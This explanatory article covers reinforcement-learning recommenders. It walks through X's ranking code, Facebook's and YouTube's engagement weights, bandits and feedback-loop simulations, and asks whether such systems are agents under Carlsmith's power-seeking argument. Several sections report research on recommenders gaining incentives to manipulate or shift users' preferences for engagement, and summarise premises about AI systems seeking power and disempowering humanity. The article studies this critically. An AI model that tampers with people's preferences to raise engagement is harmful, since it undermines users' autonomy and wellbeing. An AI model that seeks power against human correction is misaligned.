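# Reinforcement-learning recommenders that optimize long-term engagement, and whether they count as agents

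## How recommenders choose content, and why their agency is disputed

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items such as videos, posts, songs or products for a particular user. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, according to Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted recommenders in the 2010s and now use them to select the posts and videos in the main feeds of YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X.

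Most recommenders predict how the user will respond to each item and put the items with the best predicted responses at the top. Some companies use reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase its total reward over time. The reward is usually some measure of use, so such a recommender can learn to favour a video that brings people back next week over one that gets a click today.

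Researchers disagree about whether recommenders that use reinforcement learning to optimize long-term engagement count as agents. The dispute matters because a well-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe concerns systems that plan. Companies have run recommenders on enormous numbers of people for years, so these systems are a test of whether commercial pressure turns narrow tools into systems that plan.

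### One request, from start to finish

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to study because it has published much of its code. It released code in 2023 and 2025, and a new version on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). When a user opens the app's For You feed, the phone sends a request, and X's servers have to return a page of posts quickly. *DEGR* (2026) describes the usual industrial set-up, in which a session is a stretch of continuous browsing that contains several requests, and each request runs the whole procedure again.

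X (2026) first fetches the user's recent likes, replies and shares, along with the list of accounts the user follows. The next step, candidate retrieval, selects a small set of posts to consider, because no company can run its most careful model on every item while someone waits. *GRank* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system serving 400 million active users on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, reports that a large service's catalogue runs to billions of items. X retrieves candidates from two pools, one of recent posts from accounts the user follows and one of posts from other accounts. To search the second pool, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely become candidates.

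In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced retrieval in the 2025 version of X's code and found that it produced about 1,700 posts. X removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts that are too old (more than 48 hours in the 2025 code).

Ranking works on what remains. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, estimates for each post the probability of fifteen responses. Most are welcome to the platform: a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to read, a decision to follow the author. Four are not: the user may mark the post as uninteresting, mute the author, block the author or report the post. X then combines the estimates into one number:

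score = Σ wᵢ × P(responseᵢ)

Here P is the estimated probability of a response and w is the weight that X attaches to it, positive for a like and negative for a block.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) distinguishes between the two parts of that formula. The likelihood of a reply is a forecast that data can prove wrong, while the value of a reply is the company's judgment. In the weights it published in August 2026, X cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. A post with a 2% chance of a reply now gets 0.10 points for it instead of 0.27, although the user is just as likely to reply. In the 2025 release, X set all thirty ranking weights to a default of zero and withheld the real values, so Bekavac and Mayer could establish which responses X predicted but not which ones it rewarded.

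Before sorting posts, X lowers the scores of those by authors who appear repeatedly, so that one prolific account does not fill the screen. It also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. With the default settings of the 2025 code, a reply from such an account kept about 56% of its score. X then sorts the posts, keeps the top ones, checks them again for spam and violence, and mixes in advertisements. The user sees the resulting slate, which is the set of items displayed at one time.

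X's ranker scores each post independently of the other candidates. Some firms add a re-ranking stage that optimizes the order of the whole slate. This is a far larger problem, since there are about 37 quadrillion ways to fill ten places from fifty candidates. The model in *DEGR* generates a single sequence directly instead of generating several and choosing among them. Recommenders are divided into stages to limit computation, and some companies have begun to drop that division. Baidu has run retrieval and ranking as one system in its mobile app since February 2026, according to *UNIQUE* (2026). *TGR* (2026) describes replacing the older stages one at a time and using a model that generates whole slates.

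According to Narayanan, users respond to less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Engagement means the responses a service can observe, such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and return visits. The service logs these responses, and Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

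The log affects later slates in two ways. The next request, perhaps a minute later, uses a history that includes the latest responses, so the same model produces a different slate. At longer intervals, engineers retrain the model on the accumulated log. The new model then learns from responses to posts that the old model picked, and the log doesn't show how the user would have responded to the posts it didn't pick.

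### Rewards now and rewards later

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes these events in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The recommender is the "agent" and the user is its environment. The state is what the system knows about the user at that moment, typically the sequence of items so far. The policy is the rule that picks an action given the state, and on a feed the action is a slate. X's policy, in this sense, is everything it does between fetching the user's history and returning a page of posts. The reward is a number the system receives afterwards, such as minutes watched or a weighted count of likes and replies.

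A myopic system learns only from the immediate response to each recommendation. X's published score is of this type. It adds up the likely responses to the post in question and has no term for what the user will do at the next request. To bring later requests in, reinforcement learning works with the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward from this request, R₂ the reward from the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later rewards count.

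Suppose a recommender is choosing between two slates. Slate A consists of sensational clips. The user watches for 10 minutes, feels slightly put off, and watches for only 4 minutes at each of the next two requests. Slate B gets 7 minutes at all three requests. With γ at 0, only the current request counts, and A wins by 10 to 7. With γ at 0.9, the return is about 16.8 for A and 19.0 for B. The preference switches from A to B at a γ of roughly 0.62. In this case the longer view also happens to suit the user better, but the return measures only watch time. A high γ would equally favour a slate that earned little today and made the user easier to keep watching tomorrow.

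The horizon is how far into the future rewards still affect a choice. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps after the first counts for 35% of its full value; with a γ of 0.99, it counts for 90%. Designers choose the length of a step, so ten steps last a few minutes if each step is a request and ten days if each step is a day.

Companies care about revenue and returning users, Narayanan observes, but have no good way to measure what a single choice of post contributes to either. They use engagement as a proxy because they get feedback on it for every post. Reinforcement learning on long-run engagement appeals to them because it tries to link each choice of post to those goals more directly.

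### Tool or agent

A recommender with a long-run objective seems to act partly like a tool, which responds when someone uses it, and partly like an agent, which pursues outcomes. Like a search engine, it returns a list when it receives a request and then stops. But its training favoured that kind of list because of what users did afterwards, and no engineer specified how the system should bring about that behaviour.

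The standard reinforcement learning textbook calls anything that learns and makes decisions an "agent" (quoted in Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023). Every reinforcement-learning recommender is an agent by that definition, even one that ignores future rewards (γ = 0), so the term doesn't settle the dispute. Chan and colleagues' paper, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more it finds its own way to a goal, acts without a human in between, behaves as if it had a measurable objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over time. On this view, even a simple predictive algorithm gains some agency if its training leads it to shift users' interests instead of predicting them better.

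Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the role of the people who build and profit from these systems. Chan and colleagues share this concern and agree that people remain responsible. They still use the word "agency" because they think developers do not fully control what machine-learning systems do, and that denying the systems' agency makes this harder to notice.

### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking

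Much of the interest in the label "agent" comes from arguments about far more capable systems. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the best-known version in six premises about the world by 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties: advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
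2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Building them so that they never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would do so on some inputs but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
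6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith assigned a rough probability to each premise and arrived at about 5% for the whole chain. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith says a system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer real power today, such as science, hacking and persuasion, the last of which is relevant here. He defines agentic planning as making and carrying out plans toward objectives using a model of the world. The model has to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and the system has to choose actions because they lead to outcomes that score well. Carlsmith doesn't require a particular algorithm, only that the system comes close enough to this for someone to predict its behaviour by assuming it plans this way. AlphaGo, the program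 that plays the board game Go, counts as an agentic planner. A thermostat does not, and neither does a program that writes business plans on demand without using them to choose its own actions.

Strategic awareness requires a model that represents reasonably accurately what would result from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

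Planning and awareness matter to the argument because power is useful for almost any objective, so a system with both has a reason to acquire it. A system without them may still do a lot of harm, but Carlsmith expects that harm to be easier to contain, because the system won't work to keep its power when people try to correct it. If recommenders belong in this group, their failures are serious, like those of a dangerous product, but the owner can withdraw the system.

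Recommenders are evidence about Carlsmith's second premise, which concerns incentives, and both sides can cite them. Carlsmith lists "predicting human responses" among the tasks that don't seem to need agentic planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level of performance he saw in 2021. That is a fair description of X's ranker, and some of the world's largest companies depend on systems like it. He also warns that claims of the form "humans do this task by planning, so a machine must too" have a poor record. If the most valuable applications turn out to be like this one, the premise weakens, and he says he would find that a substantial comfort.

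The opposing reading starts from the fact that companies moved beyond prediction. Some wanted users to come back, found that predicting clicks was a poor way to achieve this, and began training systems on delayed outcomes. They could do this without wanting an agent. This fits Carlsmith's reasons for expecting planners: they are useful, they may be the most efficient option given the available techniques, and they can arise as by-products of optimizing something else. He quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that customers want results and accept advice only as a substitute, just as a driver wants to reach the destination rather than have good directions.

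Modular design complicates both views of whether a recommender is an agent. Carlsmith imagines a set of programs that together do a chief executive's planning. One proposes plans, another predicts their earnings, and a third checks whether they are legal. The combination plans even though no single program does. A recommender also has several parts, so a conclusion about the ranking model alone may not hold for the whole service, which includes retrieval, re-ranking and regular retraining.

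### Effects, incentives and agency

In public debate, people tend to confuse three questions about a recommender, namely whether it affects its users, whether training rewards it for doing so, and whether it is an agent.

Measuring a recommender's effects on people requires studying people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reviews research which found that changes to recommender algorithms can alter moods, beliefs and preferences. These effects can occur without reinforcement learning or a long horizon. It is also hard to separate the algorithm's influence from users' own choices. Some people argue that YouTube's algorithm leads viewers down rabbit holes, and others that viewers go there by themselves. Narayanan replies that such patterns emerge from the algorithm and viewers together, and that researchers are not close to being able to observe the feedback loops in full.

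Whether training rewards a recommender for influencing users depends on the objective, the data and how users react. The thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) simulated a news platform on which users' political opinions shifted with what they saw. It gave the recommenders incentives designed to encourage manipulation, in order to show that manipulation was feasible, and stated explicitly that this did not prove it was happening on real platforms. Such an incentive can also exist where nobody chose reinforcement learning. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that when a company repeatedly retrains and adjusts a click predictor and keeps the versions that raise profits, this process may also favour long-term manipulation.

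Whether a recommender counts as an agent depends on how it arrives at its choices. Lin and colleagues divide reinforcement-learning methods into model-based methods, which use a model of how the user's state will change, and model-free methods, which learn the policy directly. A model-free recommender can learn that a certain slate of items increases engagement for a certain kind of user without representing why. That counts against calling it a planner, though it is not decisive under Carlsmith's looser standard. Carlsmith leaves open the case of AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft with complex strategies over long stretches of time, because it is unclear whether anything inside it comes close to representing the long-term consequences of its moves.

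Whether a system changes its users, has an incentive to change them, and plans to do so are separate questions, and the answers can differ for the same system. A myopic click predictor can change what millions of people believe without being rewarded for it or planning it. A policy with γ close to 1 can have a strong incentive to change its users but fail because people are hard to change or because the log contains too little evidence of how to change them. AlphaGo plans its moves but doesn't change people's opinions. An experiment showing that a feed made its users angrier therefore establishes an effect, but determining whether the system had an incentive to cause it, or planned to, requires examining the objective and the model.

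## Ranking by predicted responses: click models and bandits

Most ranking models are trained by supervised learning, which means they learn from past cases with recorded outcomes. For a click model, each case is a log entry containing the data the service had about the user at the time, the post it showed, and whether the user clicked. From a very large number of these entries, the model learns to predict whether a user will click on a post they haven't seen yet.

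### How a click model learns

Narayanan summarizes the model's task as working out how people similar to a given user responded to posts similar to a given post. People count as similar if they follow the same accounts or share a language, age or town, but most importantly if they have responded to the same things before. Posts count as similar if they cover the same topic or attract the same people. The model usually also uses the user's device, location and most recent activity.

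A model can pick up facts about users that nobody entered. Some Netflix subscribers complained that the service seemed to choose film thumbnails by race, for example by showing Black subscribers a picture of two minor characters who were Black. Netflix answered that it doesn't ask subscribers about race. Narayanan sees no contradiction between the complaint and the answer, because viewing history alone can carry information about race.

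The model turns all these inputs into a single number, z, and a standard formula turns z into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

During training, the computer compares each forecast with what the user did and adjusts the model to reduce its errors. The usual measure of error is log loss:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. A forecast of 5% has a loss of 3.00 if the user clicks and 0.05 if not. For a forecast of 20%, the losses are 1.61 and 0.22. If 5 out of every 100 users in this position click, the average loss is 0.199 for the 5% forecast and 0.292 for the 20% forecast. The average loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true rate, so training pushes the model towards accurate probabilities.

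Because the clicks in the log have already happened, a model can reduce its loss on them only by predicting them more accurately, not by making anyone click more.

### From forecasts to a ranking

A service usually predicts several responses to each post and takes a weighted sum of them, as X does. Suppose a service predicts clicks, comments and shares. It weights a click at 1 and a share at 5, and its managers are deciding whether to weight a comment at 1 or 5.

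| Post | Click | Comment | Share | Score if a comment counts 1 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity news | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.260 | 0.300 |
| Argument about a new bike lane | 8% | 6% | 1% | 0.190 | 0.430 |
| Recipe | 10% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.305 | 0.325 |

With the lower weight, the recipe comes first, the celebrity news second and the argument last. With the higher weight, the forecasts stay the same, but the argument moves to first place, followed by the recipe and the celebrity news.

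### Facebook's weights

Facebook went through a version of this on a large scale. In 2010 it ranked posts with EdgeRank, a formula that engineers set entirely by hand. The formula combined the user's closeness to the poster with a weight for the type of post (photos counted for more than text) and marked posts down as they aged. Machine learning later replaced it. In January 2018 Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would prioritize posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

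Narayanan pieced together Facebook's formula from the company's public descriptions and from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Like X today, Facebook added up weighted predictions of the user's responses, then adjusted the total for the user's closeness to the poster. Narayanan reads that adjustment as an attempt to resist optimizing for engagement. If users preferred friends' posts to brands' posts, the model would learn this from the log without help. He thinks engineers added the preference by hand because they hoped it would raise long-term satisfaction, which the model couldn't measure.

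A reshare weighed 30 times as much as a like, so a 1% chance of a reshare counted as much as a 30% chance of a like. Emoji reactions, including the angry face, weighed five times as much as a like, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Staff put together the first version of the system in just over a month, according to an internal note cited by CNN Business. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company had drawn on significant research and tested several versions before launch.

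Publishers noticed the change. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported on an email that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, sent to Facebook. A BuzzFeed post listing things that white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to find an audience. Peretti, whose company depended on Facebook traffic and who was therefore not a neutral source, blamed the new ranking.

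Facebook's staff realized in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 the company cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5. It also cut the weight of an emoji reaction to 1.5, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. Comments kept a high weight. Narayanan suspects that this fix backfired too, because divisive posts reliably get comments, but he says nobody can be sure without further leaks.

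Much of this evidence is inferred from the weights and from complaints, but Facebook employees made a more direct claim in an internal plan. They proposed to stop using one model of onward sharing to rank posts of any kind. The company had already stopped using it for posts about civic affairs and health, and the employees cited "proven effects on misinformation". They also intended to check growth measures such as the number of sessions.

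### YouTube's switch to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails, often sexualized, spread across the site. It then switched to ranking by expected watch time, so that a video users ignore counts as zero and one they abandon after a minute counts as one minute.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system with one neural network that picks candidates and another that ranks them. The ranking network learns to separate clicked videos from ignored ones, as a click model does, but its training weights each clicked video by how long the user watched it and gives each ignored video a weight of one. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains this method.

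If YouTube displays a video 1,000 times and 50 people click and watch for four minutes on average, the clicks carry a total weight of 200 and the 950 ignored displays carry a weight of 950. The network learns the ratio between these weights, 200/950, or about 0.21. The true average is 200 minutes over 1,000 displays, or 0.20 minutes, and the two stay close as long as few people click. Suppose a clickbait video attracts 100 clicks from 1,000 displays, but its viewers watch for only half a minute on average. A click model would rank it first, at 10% against 5%. The watch-time model would rank it well behind, at 50/900, or about 0.06.

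Watch time is a better proxy than clicks for what viewers value, though people also watch things they later regret. Predicting it doesn't lengthen the model's horizon, because the model still estimates the response to one recommendation without accounting for whether the viewer comes back tomorrow.

### How a model's choices become its training data

Engineers retrain a ranking model on responses to its own recommendations, so an early mistake can persist. Suppose a model slightly underestimates how much a cooking fan would enjoy astronomy. It never recommends an astronomy video, so the log contains clicks on cooking videos but no evidence that the estimate is wrong. After several rounds of retraining, the fan's feed may contain only cooking videos, although the engineers didn't intend that and the training didn't optimize for it.

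Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop. They created 100 artificial users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. Each user chose one item per step, favouring items that suited their tastes and items near the top of the list. The researchers compared six recommenders:

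- one that ranked items by popularity;
- one that matched items' attributes to users' interests, known as content filtering;
- one that relied on the choices of a user's social contacts;
- matrix factorization, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item from past choices;
- one that put items in random order;
- an ideal recommender with access to users' true tastes.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained each recommender once, after 50 steps, and let it run for another 50. In the other, they waited ten steps and then retrained it at each of the next 90. All results are averages over ten simulated worlds.

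To measure how similar users' choices had become, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. They compared this overlap with the overlap under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same things. After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, the overlap rose above the ideal level under every recommender except the random one, and it kept growing without making users better off. Users who benefited less from the recommendations tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most.

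The loop narrowed the simulated users' behaviour even though their tastes never changed, so a log of narrowing behaviour can't by itself show that preferences shifted.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, assumed the opposite, that exposure changes what people want. In their simulation, a single user has an interest score for each of 100 items, initially between −1 and 1, and is more likely to click on items with higher scores. Each time the system displays an item, its score moves by a fixed amount in one direction if the user clicks and in the other direction if not. That amount varies between items and is at most 0.01.

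With the largest step, an item that starts at 1 has a 73% chance of a click, so its score rises by about 0.005 on average each time the system displays it. This makes the next click a little more likely. An item that starts at −1 has a 27% chance and drifts downwards at the same rate, so small initial differences grow into extremes. Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. They prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions for any item that the system keeps displaying.

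One recommender, called the Oracle, had perfect information about the user's current interests and displayed the five highest-scoring items at each step. Over 5,000 steps, it drove interests to extremes much faster than a recommender that chose at random, though random recommendations also caused drift. Better forecasting therefore doesn't prevent the problem and can speed it up.

The drift in this simulation follows from the rule the researchers wrote for the user. They acknowledge that a service can't observe interests directly and that they treated items as independent of one another. Finding out whether real people respond to exposure this way would require experiments on people.

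A live test shows that personalization doesn't have to narrow what people read. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-month experiment on the website of Aftenposten, a Norwegian newspaper. For some readers, a personalized algorithm determined 20% of each article's ranking score. These readers clicked more, read a wider range of articles and concentrated less on the most popular ones than readers who got the newspaper's usual ranking.

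This is compatible with the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, who measured recommenders against ideal recommendations, whereas Aftenposten measured its algorithm against a ranking without personalization. In the simulation, too, ranking by popularity made users more alike than any personalized method did. A month of slight personalization is also weak evidence of what years of retraining would do.

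### Explore or exploit

A recommender can escape the loop by sometimes displaying items it is unsure about. The user would probably have preferred a safer choice, but their response improves later recommendations. Statisticians have long studied this trade-off as the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts can exploit, by playing the machine that has paid best so far, or explore, by trying the others to learn more about them. A gambler who only exploits may keep playing a mediocre machine because a better one happened to pay badly at first.

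In a bandit model of a news site, each article is a slot machine and a click is the payout. The site sees the reader's response only to the article it displays. Researchers judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, which is the expected number of clicks it loses by not always choosing the best article.

The simplest method is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε, say 5%, the system shows a random article, and otherwise it shows the one with the highest click rate so far. It wastes many of its random picks on articles it has already shown thousands of times with few clicks.

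Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each article's estimated click rate and display the article with the highest total. In one common version, the bonus is α/√n, where n is the number of times the system has displayed the article and α sets how much the system explores. With α at 1, an article with a 5% click rate after 10,000 displays scores 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. A newer article with a 3% rate after 100 displays scores 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13, so the system picks the newer one. The newer article's bonus shrinks with every display. If its click rate stays at 3%, its score falls below the older article's once it has been displayed about 1,100 times.

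Thompson sampling explores at random, and explores more when it is less certain. It keeps a range of plausible click rates for each article, draws one rate at random from each range and displays the article with the highest draw. In the usual version for clicks, the range is a beta distribution with two parameters that both start at 1. Each click adds 1 to the first parameter, and each display without a click adds 1 to the second. After 5 clicks in 100 displays, most draws fall between roughly 2% and 11%. After 500 clicks in 10,000 displays, they fall between about 4.6% and 5.4%. The article with fewer displays will therefore often get the higher draw and be displayed again. As its displays accumulate, draws far above its actual click rate become rare.

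### Yahoo's front page

In their basic form, these methods don't distinguish between readers. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) developed one that does, for Yahoo's front page. The page highlighted one article from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. Articles came and went quickly and many visitors were new, so there was often little history to learn from.

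A contextual bandit receives a description of the situation before each choice, in this case a list of numbers x about the reader. LinUCB, the team's algorithm, assumes that an article's expected click rate is a weighted sum of those numbers. It chooses the article a with the highest value of

xᵀθₐ + α √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

The first term is the estimated click rate for this reader, where θₐ holds the learned weights for article a. The second term is the exploration bonus, where the matrix Aₐ summarizes the readers who have already been shown the article. Aₐ starts as the identity matrix, and each display adds xxᵀ to it. The bonus shrinks as the article is shown to more readers similar to this one.

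The formula is simpler if each reader belongs to exactly one group, so that x has a 1 for that group and 0 everywhere else. The bonus is then α/√(1 + n), where n is the number of times the article has been shown to that group. An article shown 9,999 times to sports fans has a bonus of 0.01α for the next sports fan. If it has been shown only 24 times to gardeners, its bonus for the next gardener is 0.2α. LinUCB therefore keeps testing a popular article on the people for whom its appeal is still uncertain.

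Li and colleagues described each reader with six numbers. Five measured how closely the reader resembled each of five groups with similar tastes, and the sixth was a constant. To compare algorithms without running them all on live traffic, they used records from May 2009, when Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to some visitors. They went through the log one event at a time. If the algorithm being tested picked the article that Yahoo had shown, they kept the event and let the algorithm learn from the response. Otherwise they discarded the event. With ten articles in the pool, this keeps about one event in ten. They proved that the kept events give an unbiased estimate of how the algorithm would perform live, provided that each event is independent of the ones before it.

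LinUCB and other algorithms were tuned on about 4.7 million events from one day and tested on about 36 million from the following week. LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored who the reader was, and its advantage was larger when data were scarce.

The study also measured how much careless exploration lowered the click rate. It compared traffic on which an algorithm was still experimenting with traffic on which it only used what it had learned. On the second kind, epsilon-greedy and UCB, both without reader information, got about 1.6 times the click rate of random choice. While experimenting, UCB dropped only to 1.57 times, but epsilon-greedy dropped to 1.33.

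### What exploration is worth

In industry, it has been hard to show that exploration is worthwhile. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem on one of the largest short-video platforms, with billions of users. Companies normally evaluate a change with an A/B test, in which a random group of users receives the change and is compared with everyone else. For exploration, these tests often give neutral or negative results. The users who receive unfamiliar videos get worse recommendations, while any good video they help discover also becomes available to the comparison group.

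The Google team therefore split the videos along with the users. For example, 5% of users might see only one 5% share of the videos, while another 5% of users see only a different share. The team usually kept all of a creator's videos in the same share, so that discoveries in one group couldn't affect the other through the creator's other videos. One group got the platform's existing system, which had no explicit exploration. The other got the same system with some slots reserved for new videos and for videos that few people had yet responded to.

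The researchers stopped favoring a video after it had received a fixed number of positive responses, then ranked it like any other and counted how many videos went on to succeed. This kept the exploration itself from inflating the results.

| Positive responses after special treatment ended | Period | Change in number of videos reaching this level |
|---|---|---|
| more than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
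| more than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| more than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| more than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| more than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Over three months, exploration produced about 50% more hits at each level of popularity, including the very top, so the reserved slots did more than briefly boost weak videos. The gap between the groups also widened over time, which the researchers attribute to creators making more videos that found an audience. Part of the gain therefore came from creators responding to a better chance of success, not from the software alone.

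The table counts successful videos rather than satisfied users. To connect the two, Su and colleagues ran another experiment, in which they withheld a random portion of the videos from some users for four weeks and counted the daily users predicted to be satisfied by a model trained on surveys. They conclude that a larger stock of discoverable videos improves the long-term experience. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the experiment removed videos at random, whereas exploration adds videos that it has uncovered.

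The team later built exploration into the platform's ranking with a neural linear bandit. It keeps the large neural network and applies a method much like LinUCB's to its final layer, where estimating uncertainty takes little computation.

### What a bandit leaves out

A click model ranks an astronomy video only by the response it predicts. A bandit may also show the video because the response, whatever it is, will improve later choices. It can therefore give up clicks now for more clicks later.

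That stake is limited to what the system will have learned. A bandit assumes that its choice doesn't alter the situations it will face, so it treats the next reader, or the same reader tomorrow, as unaffected by what it showed. The replay test at Yahoo relied on the same assumption. Lin and colleagues left bandits out of their survey of reinforcement learning because they regard them as different from full reinforcement learning, which includes probabilities for how each action changes the user's state.

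In the earlier example of two slates, a bandit that learns from the minutes watched at each request would learn to choose the sensational slate, which led to more minutes at first and fewer at the next two visits. The bandit would record the drop at those visits but would have no way to attribute it to the slate that caused it.

In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, UCB and Thompson sampling both soon settled on a handful of items and drove the user's interest in them to extremes. They did this more slowly than the recommender with perfect information, and a larger pool of items slowed them further because they had more to explore. When the researchers kept adding new items, UCB more or less stopped the drift, and Thompson sampling stopped it once the pool grew fast enough. But both algorithms estimated each item's appeal as if it were fixed, while their own recommendations were changing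 it.

The fastest drift came from a recommender that Jiang and colleagues call the Optimal Oracle. It had information about how much each display would change the user's interest, and it chose the items whose appeal would grow fastest, which also maximized long-run clicks. A bandit cannot do this because it has no way to represent how its choices affect the user. Full reinforcement learning represents those effects, and recommenders that companies train on long-term engagement use it to estimate a slate's effect on engagement several visits later.

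## Reinforcement learning for long-run engagement

Full reinforcement learning treats the user's situation at the next request as partly a result of what the system showed at this one.

### Recommendation as a decision process

Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices whose effects carry over to later choices. For recommendation, Lin and colleagues define it with a state s, an action a, a reward r(s, a), a discount factor γ and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a). The transition probability is the chance that the user will next be in state s′ if the system takes action a in state s.

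Unlike a bandit, a Markov decision process includes the probability of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything in the user's past that still matters. No service can observe all of that, but *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie et al., 2019) argues that the inputs of a good click model come close, because engineers have already worked out which parts of a user's history predict responses.

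The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the system takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s′) is the expected return from the next state onwards, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The equation splits the expected return into the immediate reward and a single number for everything after it. A system that has learned that number doesn't need to work through the individual later visits that the number summarizes.

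### An example with two topics

Suppose a service shows one video at each step, on either topic A or topic B. The user clicks on a topic A video with probability 0.5, however often the topic appears. For topic B, the click probability starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 each time the service shows the topic, up to 0.9.

A myopic ranker always shows A, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. Its forecasts are perfectly accurate, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change its choice. Over a long enough horizon, though, it earns less than a policy that always shows B:

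| Steps | Expected clicks, always A | Expected clicks, always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

With an endless horizon, the discount factor decides. Always showing A has a return of 0.5/(1 − γ). Each rise in B's click rate adds 0.1 to every later step, so always showing B has a return of

[0.3 + 0.1(γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + γ⁶)] / (1 − γ)

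B is better if the six powers of γ add up to more than 2, which happens when γ is above about 0.69. When γ is 0.9, always showing A is worth 5.0 clicks and always showing B is worth 7.2.

A bandit can also come to show B. If it tries B three times while exploring, the user's click rate for B rises to 0.6, above the rate for A. A bandit that gives most weight to recent responses will soon favour B. One that averages all past responses takes longer, because B's average over the first three showings is 0.4 and doesn't overtake A's until the sixth. In both cases the bandit tried B to estimate a click rate that it treated as fixed, and raising that rate was a side effect. A policy trained on the return shows B from the start because the later clicks outweigh the 0.3 clicks it loses in the first two steps.

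Two services could therefore show a user the same run of B videos, even though only one had an incentive to increase the user's interest in B. The calculation is the same whether B is astronomy or a conspiracy theory, so critics worry about user tampering, which is changing people's preferences to increase engagement.

### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

In this example, the click rates and the effect of each showing are known, but a real service has to learn from logs. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube learned from its logs with REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly instead of first estimating the value of each action. The system was one of many that suggested candidates for YouTube's home page and the panel beside each video. A separate model then ranked the combined suggestions.

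As in X's candidate retrieval, lists of numbers represent the user and each video. The user's list is the state, and a neural network updates it after each event. The policy assigns a probability to each of the millions of videos in the catalogue, favouring those whose lists best match the user's. The reward depends on what the user does with a recommended video and is zero if they don't click. The "long-term" return adds up rewards over only 4 to 10 hours.

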